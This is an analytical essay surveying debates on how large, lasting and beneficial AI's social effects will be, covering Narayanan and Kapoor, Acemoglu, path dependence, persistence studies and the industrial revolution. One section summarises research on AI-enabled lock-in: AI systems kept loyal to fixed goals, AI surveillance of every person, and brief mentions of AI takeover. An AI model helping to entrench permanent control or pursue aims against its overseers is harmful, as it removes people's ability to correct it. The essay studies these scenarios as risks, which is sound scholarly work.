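The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It separates three stages that people often treat as one. A review on the law website Jotwell illustrates them with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation (or application), and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Rapid invention doesn't guarantee rapid diffusion. Prospect gives two of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. Systems for predicting sepsis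 often failed in real hospitals, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations.

Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal" in the essay "AI as Normal Technology". In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) deny being AI sceptics and say that they expect profound effects. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to shape them, and that social effects will therefore come gradually even if the technology advances fast. For this reason, they said that readers who had warmed to the essay after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 might not have understood it.

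Narayanan restated the view in July 2026 and now divides diffusion into early adoption, which is already under way, and adaptation, in which organisations, laws and whole industries change to fit AI. He says adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun. He calls AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution", and makes an explicit exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

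He also argues that unreliability slows adoption, separately from habit or regulation. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose two agents both score 70%. One always gets the same seven out of ten tasks right, while the other has a 30% chance of failing at any task. An employer can give the first agent those seven tasks without checking its work, but somebody has to check everything the second agent does.

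Critics complain that the name "AI as normal technology" hides how much change the view allows. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reads Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over a few decades to something very like human-level AI, which could replace people in much of what they do, and suggests that "normal" is the wrong word. *AI is not normal technology* concedes that the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035, but predicts that AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Both criticisms seem fair. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to their opponents than to ITIF on how much AI will change society, and disagree with those opponents mainly about how fast the change will come and how much control people will keep.

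### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024, he estimated how far AI would raise total factor productivity, the efficiency with which an economy turns labour and capital into output. He used Hulten's theorem, under which the gain roughly equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving.

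He assumed that about 19.9% of the economy's tasks were exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which gives 0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 4.6% of tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cut the labour cost of a task by 27%, and labour made up about 53.5% of the total cost, so the saving was 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 14.4%. The gain is then 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

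*AI Economics* (2026) writes the same calculation as a product of four factors and compares two teams that used it. Because the factors multiply, moderate changes in several of them change the answer a lot. The first row below is Acemoglu's, and the others are illustrations.

| Tasks open to AI | Share profitable within ten years | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
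| 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 50% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 80% | 50% | 8.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 27% |

The last row is about 2.4% a year, which would be an exceptional decade for a rich country. The formula is reliable only for small changes, so the bottom rows are rough. Better AI raises all three inputs at once, so estimates based on the tools of 2023 go out of date quickly. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) kept Acemoglu's framework but used more recent studies and a wider range of occupations.

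The more serious limitation of Acemoglu's estimate is that it counts only savings on tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a blog post, objects that he sets aside the most important ways AI could raise productivity, especially through research, and suggests that wider use of AI in research could double productivity growth. If productivity would otherwise grow by 1% a year, doubling that for a decade would add about 10% to its level, roughly fifteen times Acemoglu's figure. Nobody has shown that this will happen, but Acemoglu's estimate can't refute the argument because it leaves out research. It is best read as a forecast of what the AI of its time would do for existing work.

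### What divides believers and sceptics

Fisher and Severini call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". They divide both transformationalists and sceptics into strong and weak camps, according to how much uncertainty each camp admits.

| Camp | Position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalists | AI will inevitably transform society | Ray Kurzweil, inventor |
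| Weak transformationalists | Transformation is likely, but certain conditions must hold | Nick Bostrom, philosopher |
| Weak sceptics | Long-range prediction is worthwhile, but it points to slower growth | Theodore Modis, forecaster |
| Strong sceptics | Nobody can predict technology far ahead, or it is not worth the effort | Margaret Boden, philosopher |

Fisher and Severini place Acemoglu near the strong sceptics because he refused to look more than ten years ahead. Karnofsky's probabilities make him a weak transformationalist. Narayanan and Kapoor fit none of the four positions very well, since they expect a transformation but decline to describe the world after it.

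Three questions divide the camps, and Fisher and Severini think that technical knowledge cannot settle any of them.

- Can a machine that isn't alive be intelligent, and could we tell if it were?
- How far ahead, and on the basis of how much history, is it reasonable to predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, stay steady or stall?

On the third question, they explain that progress speeds up if innovations arrive faster than bottlenecks, and stalls if bottlenecks multiply faster. Kurzweil believes that each technology eventually levels off but that a steeper one always replaces it, so the overall curve keeps rising. Modis thinks that the overall curve will level off too. Both approaches have produced wrong forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal output and human thought, and concluded that the curve of progress would become vertical by 2025 at the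 latest. In 2005 Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but it is now about 92% in the United States.

Fisher and Severini are right that nobody can prove an answer to these questions in advance. But the question about intelligence matters less to the size of the change than they suggest. If a machine does an accountant's work, the accountant's job changes whether or not the machine truly understands anything.

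### What the evidence of 2026 bears on

Measured AI capabilities have risen quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The same month, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46%.

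These results support the transformationalists' view that AI will not soon run out of room to improve. In July 2026 Narayanan argued that language models seemed nowhere close to the great leaps of human scientific creativity, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November, is a major exception and counts against this argument, although Alpöge says he guided the approach until near the end.

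The same results do not answer the objection that the slowest part of a process limits its overall pace. OpenAI's agents still do much better on some parts of research than on others. METR's headline measure also counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time, and few employers could rely on a worker with that success rate.

Claims about social effects need their own evidence, which is modest so far. Revelio Labs, an employment-data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots, which suggests that AI played a part but does not prove it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service,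 sales or offices, usually for less pay. In the Philippines, however, contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to an industry association cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026).

Narayanan argues that demand for work often grows when it becomes cheaper, and points out that despite capable AI, employment of radiologists has grown and that of translators has held steady. Call centres seem to be an exception, at least worldwide. But their employment fell by about 5% in nearly three years, which looks more like gradual diffusion than sudden replacement in one of the occupations most exposed to chatbots.

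Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests of whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies, and two of them now give different results. One is whether AI systems are materially improving their own training without human oversight. OpenAI's agents do a growing share of AI research, though people still assign the tasks, so on this test AI is moving towards a break with the past but has not reached it. The other is whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. The call-centre figures fit the slower pattern. Both results fit Narayanan's view that AI's capabilities are far ahead of its use, and also the view that large social effects are coming but have barely started.

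### Size without an assumed direction

The general-purpose technology argument doesn't depend on whether past changes were good. Steam power supports it because steam transformed work, cities and war, and this would still be true if historians decided that early factory workers had been left worse off. The labour-replacement argument predicts faster growth, but it is neutral too, because output could grow tenfold while most people lost their incomes or their political power. Karnofsky's list of what might follow automated research includes both a world run by digital people and one run by AI with aims that conflict with ours. Acemoglu's formula adds up cost savings, so a large result would indicate high productivity but not whether life had improved.

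Vinge's successors usually put the competition argument in a form that assumes a direction, since it predicts a result that nobody wants, but the argument works without that assumption. Suppose AI also improves both firms' products, so that each earns 5 if both adopt it and 6 if it adopts alone, while each still earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if it holds back alone. Each firm still does better by adopting, whatever its rival does, but now both earn more than if both had held back. Competitive pressure can therefore spread AI in cases where the firms end up better off as well as in cases where they end up worse off. Whether people will be glad of it depends on the payoffs, which cannot be inferred from the pressure alone.

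## What it means for the change to last

The arguments that AI will cause a large change don't establish how long the change would last, and people who agree that the effects of AI will last may mean different things by "last".

- A change is irreversible if the old state does not return.
- A change amounts to lock-in if the new state itself stays fixed.
- A change makes a lasting difference if the world stays different from how it would otherwise have been.

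The shift to agriculture is clearly irreversible. Foraging could feed only a small fraction of the eight billion people now alive, so humanity could not go back to it without mass starvation. But farming has never been locked in, because how people farm and how many of them do it have kept changing. Farmers have moved from digging sticks to ploughs to tractors, and in rich countries most people no longer farm.

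The first farmers may not have made a lasting difference. People began farming independently in the Fertile Crescent, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and probably elsewhere, within several thousand years of each other. If the people of the Fertile Crescent had kept foraging, others would almost certainly have farmed, and farming would have spread. The first farmers may have brought agriculture forward by only a few thousand years, although they probably had a longer influence on which crops, animals and languages spread.

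The basic results of calculus have not changed since the seventeenth century, but Newton's work on them made only a brief difference, because Leibniz worked them out independently about ten years later. An event can also make a lasting difference even if the state it creates does not last. The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If either the United States or China came to dominate the world through AI, its government might later change beyond recognition, yet the world could still be different from what it would have been under the other country.

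Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* gives two requirements for a change to make a lasting difference. The new state must be likely to continue once it exists, which he calls persistence, and the old state must have been likely to continue without the change, which he calls complement persistence. The change from foraging to agriculture easily meets the first requirement, but it may not meet the second, because foraging might have ended soon anyway.

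Even human extinction, the standard example of a permanent event, may make less lasting difference than it seems. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation on Earth eventually. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, there is only a 25% chance that the region stays empty.

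In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill measures a change by its significance, which is the average value it adds while it lasts, and its persistence, which is how long it lasts. Significance can be negative, so it combines size with direction. Suppose a law makes life better by 5 units a year and stays in force for 200 years. Its significance times its persistence is 5 × 200 = 1,000 units. If another government would have passed the same law 50 years later, passing it the first time adds only 5 × 50 = 250 units. MacAskill adjusts for this with a third measure, contingency, which is the degree to which the change would not have happened otherwise.

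### How early events can have lasting effects

A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on what happened early on, including accidents. The economist Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because most machines had it, so manufacturers kept using it. In 1989 W. Brian Arthur showed that when a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, a few chance sales early on can decide which of two rivals wins, and the better one may lose.

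A simple model called the Pólya urn shows how random events can settle into a stable pattern. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The balls could stand for the users of two rival technologies, with each newcomer copying an existing user picked at random.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is the same, so the chance of one of each is also 1/3.

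As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share of red balls less. The table shows an urn in which two thirds of the balls happen to be red at every stage. The last column gives the standard deviation of the final share, which measures how far that share is likely to end up from two thirds.

| Balls in the urn | Effect of drawing one more red on the red share | Remaining uncertainty about the final share |
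|---|---|---|
| 3 | +8.3 percentage points | 24 percentage points |
| 12 | +2.6 | 13 |
| 1,200 | +0.03 | 1.4 |

At the start, every final share of red balls from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After one draw, the expected final share is 67% if the ball was red and 33% if it was blue. One chance draw has moved the expected long-run share by a sixth of the market, and nothing in the urn tends to reverse that shift.

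Both colours continue to be drawn in this urn, but with stronger reinforcement, every draw eventually produces the same colour. For example, if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, a two-to-one lead gives red a 4/5 chance on the next draw instead of 2/3.

The urn model leaves out outside events. Someone who tips a thousand blue balls into the urn can undo a long run of reds, much as the smartphone ended Nokia's lead in mobile phones. Path dependence doesn't imply a bad outcome. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued since 1990 that there is little good evidence that any keyboard is better than QWERTY.

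Political scientists use a related idea, the critical juncture. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen (2007) define it as a period, short compared with the effects that follow, in which people's choices are substantially more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. For example, the convention that drafted the US Constitution met for less than four months, and the Constitution is still in force. Because the definition depends on what people could have done, a juncture can be critical even if they change nothing. The arrival of advanced AI could therefore be a critical juncture even if every government left its institutions as they were.

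### Lock-in through AI

The most detailed case that AI could make a state of affairs last is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that an institution with AGI could pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Past governments have failed to last because of foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion, and AGI might remove each of these causes.

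The institution first has to record its goals in enough detail to apply them to new situations. Writing is a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could store a mind that understood its goals and consult it on hard cases.

The institution then has to protect the record from errors, which is the easiest part. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If the institution keeps three copies and takes a majority vote, the chance of a wrong answer is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies in many places.

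Keeping AI systems loyal to the goals is harder. They have to learn about a changing world, and what they learn might change what they value. For important decisions, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no time to drift. It could also give several copies the same facts in a different order and check whether they agree. A very cautious institution could ban philosophy and new technology so that its systems never met an unforeseen case.

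All this assumes that people can make AI systems pursue the goals they intend, a problem nobody has yet solved. Finnveden and colleagues point out that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. The systems don't have to be smarter than people, and because a dominant institution could ban rival systems, its own could be slow and expensive.

Finally, the institution has to defeat every challenge. If AI systems do all the work it depends on, including soldiering and policing, a strike or a mutiny cannot bring it down. It could also assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware that may match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be about $7 trillion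 a year, which a very rich world could afford.

| Step | Technical or political | Confidence of Finnveden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Record the goals | Technical | High |
| Protect the record | Technical | High |
| Keep AI systems loyal | Technical | Lower |
| Defeat challenges once dominant | Mostly technical | High |
| Become dominant | Political | They assume it |
| Choose to fix the goals | Political | They discuss it briefly |

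The argument is about what would be feasible, and whether it would happen depends on political steps. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Great powers have rarely agreed on anything so ambitious. Karnofsky relied on lock-in for his claim that this may be the most important century, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

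MacAskill replies that nobody needs to achieve permanent control in one step. A world government might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk of failure changes from stage to stage. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in every stage, it has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which together last over 10,000 years, but it will certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each stage, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling.

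Longer lives could also help rulers keep power. MacAskill asks readers to imagine a Stalin who never died and filled his army with copies of himself. However, Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing, so the loyal copies seem more important than the long life.

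Lock-in can happen without a dictator. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that countries could use AI to make promises they can never take back, such as a commitment to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction. A democracy could use similar methods to protect basic rights. Because the steps are the same whether the goals are good or bad, knowing that lock-in is possible doesn't tell us which kind to expect.

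Writers also disagree about the term "lock-in". Finnveden and colleagues count an event as lock-in if it greatly narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes, even if society keeps changing within that range. MacAskill finds the term awkward and prefers "persistent path-dependence". *Here Are The Pathways* accepts that his phrase may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it is short and conveys the main point.

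MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread), leaving about two thirds. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### Evidence from history

Economists have looked for lasting differences by comparing places with different pasts. Nathan Nunn (2008) estimated how many people the slave trades took from each of 52 present-day African countries between 1400 and 1900, using shipping records and documents on enslaved people's ethnic origins. He then compared those numbers, adjusted for land area, with the countries' incomes in 2000.

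Countries that had lost more people to the slave trades were poorer. In Nunn's main estimates, countries that had lost twice as many people per square kilometre tended to have incomes roughly 7% lower. Nunn also found evidence against the explanation that traders had raided places that were already poor. The worst-affected areas had tended to be densely populated, which usually indicates prosperity. He got similar results when he used each country's distance from overseas slave markets to predict how many people it had lost.

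Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) looked for persistent attitudes in about 320 German towns that had Jewish communities at the time of the Black Death. In many of these towns, people blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them, while in others there was no such attack. The towns with medieval pogroms had more anti-Jewish violence in the 1920s and gave the Nazi Party a larger share of their votes. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, which fits the idea that parents had passed their attitudes on to their children.

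The economist Morgan Kelly, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), questioned whether results like these could be trusted. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so two unrelated things can easily appear to be linked. If incomes fall and medieval pogroms become more common from north to south, the two will be correlated even if neither affected the other. Neighbouring places also add less information than the same number of unrelated places would, since a second town ten kilometres away may largely repeat the evidence from the first.

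Conley and Kelly (2024), in a longer paper with the same title, show how serious this can be by simulating 250 towns scattered over a map. They gave each town two characteristics, generated separately but with neighbouring towns resembling each other. The average of a characteristic over the 250 towns was about as uncertain as an average over twelve independent towns. A standard test should have found a link between the two characteristics about 5% of the time, but it found one 38% of the time.

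They then retested one leading result from each of 30 published studies, allowing for regional patterns and similarities between neighbours. The table gives p-values for the two studies above. A p-value is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if no link exists, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

| Study | Original method | With simple geographical trends | With the full correction |
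|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn, slave trades | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.09 or 0.24 |
| Voigtländer and Voth, pogroms | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |

Conley and Kelly used two methods, which gave two corrected values for Nunn's study. The method that gave the lower value adjusts for regional patterns but makes no further adjustment for neighbours, and Conley and Kelly's checks suggest that this is adequate for Nunn's data. His result is therefore weaker than it first appeared, but still suggestive.

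Only two of the 30 studies, one on the Spanish Inquisition and one on folklore, stayed statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The Inquisition study was also the only one to pass a further test of whether regional trends and random noise could explain the result. In two thirds of the studies, the estimated effect had the opposite sign in at least one part of the map. An earlier paper by Kelly, *Understanding Persistence*, applied three simple checks to 25 studies and found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

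History may have had an effect even when a study fails the test. Conley and Kelly think the legacies of the past could be overwhelming or trivial, and the available data cannot show which. Some arguments about AI nonetheless treat long persistence as established. *Position* (2026), a paper about which values AI should follow, cites the persistence studies as evidence that values can outlive the institutions that produced them by centuries. It then argues that AI will either reinforce or destabilise the values that now hold institutions in place. AI may do this, but the historical evidence is too weak to indicate how long the effect would last. Persistence studies also cover only centuries or millennia, so even a sound one couldn't support a claim about millions of years.

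### Whether effects wash out

Many people doubt that anything done now can make a predictable difference to the distant future, because they expect later events to cancel it. A simple model makes this objection precise. Suppose an effect is worth v a year until some event cancels it, and such events occur at a constant yearly rate r. The chance that the effect survives for t years is e^(−rt), and adding up v × e^(−rt) over all future time gives an expected total of v/r. This total is 100 years of v if r is 1%, and 1,000 years of v if r is 0.1%.

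Tarsney includes two kinds of cancelling event in the rate r. An event may destroy the new state, or it may bring about the same state in the world where people failed to create it. If opponents would repeal a reform at a rate of 0.5% a year, and others would have introduced it anyway at the same rate, then r is 1% a year.

He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. Reducing the risk of human extinction would, on his very cautious assumption, raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. The table shows how rare cancelling events must be after that for the second option to do more good.

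| Assumptions | Cancelling events must be rarer than |
|---|---|
| People stay on Earth, and it supports as much well-being as now | One in about 80 million years |
| People settle other stars | One in about 7,400 years |
| People stay on Earth, but the money reduces the risk 5,000 times as much and Earth's surroundings support 100 times as much well-being | One in about 170 years |

The required rate varies by a factor of about 500,000 between the first row and the last, and nobody knows the real rate. The expected total should therefore be an average of the totals at each possible r, weighted by probability, rather than the total at a single best guess for r. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The effect is worth 100 years of v at the first rate and 1,000 at the second, so the expected total is 550. Using the average rate of 0.55% would give only about 182.

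Small chances of a very low rate therefore have a huge influence on the expected total. If someone is 99% sure that r is 1% but gives a 1% chance to a rate of one in a million, the expected total is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years of v. About 99% of that comes from the one-in-a-million rate. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the distant future survives the washing-out objection if people are willing to maximise expected value, but that it may depend on minuscule probabilities of enormous value. Many people think it unreasonable to let such possibilities decide what they do.

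Experience can also change how likely each rate seems. Suppose the effect has survived for 500 years. The chance of that was 0.7% at the higher rate and 61% at the lower one, so the person who thought 1% and 0.1% equally likely should now be about 99% sure of the lower rate. An arrangement that has already lasted for centuries is therefore more likely to continue than a new one.

All of this holds whether the effect is good or bad. The effect's direction matters more when the rate of cancellation is lower, but it is no easier to determine.

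Tarsney suspects that r is higher for changes to institutions and values than for extinction, because later generations can undo such changes, or make them even if we don't. MacAskill thinks AI could make r very low for institutions too. The historical record supports Tarsney's view, but it comes from a world in which rulers died and depended on other people to carry out their orders. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years and over 99% within five thousand. This assumes that some social states are impossible to leave, which a sceptic would doubt.

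The faster AI drives further change, the less we should expect a particular arrangement to last, including one that AI made possible. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years, it might also compress the upheavals that bring down laws, firms and governments. Suppose an arrangement has a 1% chance of failing for each year's worth of progress at the ordinary pace. It has a 90% chance of surviving an ordinary decade, but only a 37% chance of surviving a decade that contains a century of progress.

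This would no longer hold if important discoveries ran out, or if someone fixed an arrangement in place. Rapid change would give powerful people a strong reason to try to do so. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if wars and shifts of power came many times faster, leaders who only wanted to stay safe and in office for the rest of their lives might have to make the world far more stable than it otherwise would be. The upheaval could then end in a permanent arrangement, perhaps one that someone put together in a hurry to get through the next few years.

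## Why the net direction is hard to know

The direction of a change is hardest to judge at the beginning. In *Technological revolutions* (2007), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named three difficulties. First, the long-term effects of a technological revolution are unpredictable. Second, people's choices help cause those effects, so nobody can forecast them the way they would an eclipse. Third, a revolution may reshape culture, and perhaps human nature, so the people who eventually judge it may not share the values of those who began it. Bostrom was writing for a book on nanotechnology, and none of these difficulties is specific to AI.

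### Effects that push in opposite directions

A technology with many uses has many effects, and some of them work against each other. *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (Parson, Lempert and colleagues, 2019) lists several effects of AI that are uncertain "even as to sign". The questions in this table and most of the mechanisms come from that paper.

| Question | A mechanism for the worse | A mechanism for the better |
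|---|---|---|
| Will AI concentrate power or spread it? | Dominant companies run AI systems in their own interest | Each person has an AI agent that bargains for them |
| Will it make lives more uniform or more varied? | Millions of people take advice from the same few models | Small groups can cheaply make things to suit themselves |
| Will it reduce liberty or extend it? | Facial recognition helps governments follow people | An assistant explains people's legal rights and helps them deal with officials |
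| Will it weaken human abilities or strengthen them? | People stop practising skills that AI can supply | AI coaches people towards their own goals |

Both mechanisms in the same row can operate at once. A ride-hailing company can use AI to set drivers' pay while the drivers use AI to negotiate jointly with several companies. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) reviewed AI's possible effects area by area, also found arguments on both sides, and left the overall direction open.

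Even good estimates of AI's benefits and harms may not reveal the net direction, because the net effect can be a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose the best estimates are 1,000 units of benefit and 950 units of harm, each with a standard error of 10%. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimated net benefit is 50 units with a standard error of √(100² + 95²) ≈ 138, and the chance that AI is good on balance is only about 64%. Even halving both errors would raise that chance only to about 77% if the best estimates stayed the same.

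Parson and colleagues also noticed that writers often describe AI disasters in causal detail but tend to describe large benefits superficially. This difference may make disasters seem more likely than they are, but it could also mean that the benefits are harder to bring about.

### Gains and losses for different people

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). Some spinners lost their work, but cheap yarn created a boom in hand weaving at home before factory owners brought in power looms.

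According to Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, handloom weavers' pay rose from 75 old pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830. The paper also shows that their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 in 1850. Spinning machines had made the weavers prosperous before power looms ruined them. Kishtainy's article for the IMF describes those who remained as working 18-hour days and barely surviving.

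Meanwhile, everyone who bought cloth gained a little. Suppose power looms reduced the well-being of 240,000 weavers by 20 units each, and cheaper cloth raised the well-being of 12 million other people by half a unit each. The losses come to 4.8 million units and the gains to 6 million, so the net effect is +1.2 million. Someone who thinks losses to the very poor should count double would get 6 − 9.6 = −3.6 million. The buyers could have fully compensated the weavers and still been better off, but nobody required them to. Some economists think the possibility of compensation is enough to call a change an improvement, and others think people must actually receive it.

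AI raises the same problem wherever it makes a service slightly cheaper for many customers by replacing a smaller number of workers.

### The period and the discount rate

The direction can also depend on how much later years count. Suppose a change makes people worse off by 10 units a year for 50 years and then better off by 5 units a year for 200 years. If every year counts equally, the total is −500 + 1,000 = +500.

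Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. At a continuous discount rate r, a unit that arrives in t years counts as e^(−rt) units today. At 2% a year, a unit 50 years away counts as 0.37, and a unit 150 years away counts as 0.05.

- The costs come to 10 × (1 − e^(−1)) ÷ 0.02 ≈ 316.
- The gains come to 5 × (e^(−1) − e^(−5)) ÷ 0.02 ≈ 90.

The total is now about −226, so the change is bad on balance, although the facts are the same. The total changes sign at a discount rate of about 0.6%. At 2%, gains that lasted forever would be worth only 92 instead of 90.

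People in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them, and they may not exist. These are good reasons to discount future money or uncertain benefits, but many philosophers deny that well-being matters less merely because it comes later. Some economists reply that without discounting future well-being, the present generation would have to make enormous sacrifices for its descendants. More facts about AI would not settle this disagreement.

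Whatever the discount rate, people who live only through the first 50 years bear the harms and get none of the benefits. Even without discounting, total harms exceed total benefits until year 150.

### The effect of later choices

When market economies were emerging, many people expected them to bring equality as well as liberty by weakening the aristocracy. Parson and colleagues, drawing on work by Albert Hirschman and Elizabeth Anderson, describe how this briefly came true before large-scale industry reversed it by concentrating wealth in a few hands. Competition laws and trade unions later repaired some of the damage. No one could have predicted this sequence by studying only the industrial machinery.

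Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation benefits workers under two conditions. It must create enough demand for labour, either through new kinds of task or through hiring in related trades. Workers must also have enough power to claim a share of the gains. In Britain before 1832, fewer than 10% of men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. The same machines might have affected wages differently under other laws.

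Technical features matter as well. Parson and colleagues quote the historian Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is "neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". They point out that machine learning in 2019 needed large sets of labelled data, so developers turned to criminal justice and health, where such data existed but mistakes could do serious harm.

A forecast can change the outcome it describes, because the outcome depends on people's choices. Suppose AI will be worth +100 if governments regulate it well and −100 if they do not, and each is equally likely. The expected value is zero. If an alarming forecast persuades governments to take more care, and the chance of good regulation rises to 80%, the expected value becomes 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = +60. The forecast of disaster would probably be wrong because people had believed it. A reassuring forecast could also be wrong if it led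 governments to take less care.

In 1980 David Collingridge described a related dilemma. Early in a technology's development, people can still change its course but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, businesses and users depend on it and resist change. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes the same problem for ethicists, who may speak too early to be reliable or too late to have much influence. Parson and colleagues think the dilemma persists but that people can manage it. The partial repair of industrial inequality supports their view, though it came too late to help the weavers.

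### Britain's industrial revolution

The best-known evidence that an industrial transformation can go badly for a long time is Allen's (2009) *Engels' pause*. Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose 46%, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose another 90% and real wages rose 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

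Allen argues that the new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits took a growing share of income. Factory owners saved and invested much of those profits. In his account, this investment eventually provided enough capital to make full use of the technology, and wages then began to keep up with output.

Researchers have since questioned both of Allen's figures. Crafts used Allen's method to recalculate the growth in output and got 39%, and more recent data give almost the same result. Estimates of the wage figure vary much more.

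| Real wage series | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein (the figure Allen quotes) | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

In Feinstein's series, workers received little of the gain, while in Clark's their wages grew faster than output per worker. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the two higher series. But after two centuries, historians still disagree about how the average worker fared.

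Crafts's main objection to Allen concerns labour's share of national income. To measure changes in that share, one should adjust wages for the prices of what the economy produces. Allen had to use the prices of what workers bought, because a series for output prices did not yet exist. The two sets of prices diverged because British factories exported a lot of cloth, which was getting much cheaper. Crafts starts from a labour share of 55.8% in 1800 and multiplies it by the growth in wages divided by the growth in output per worker.

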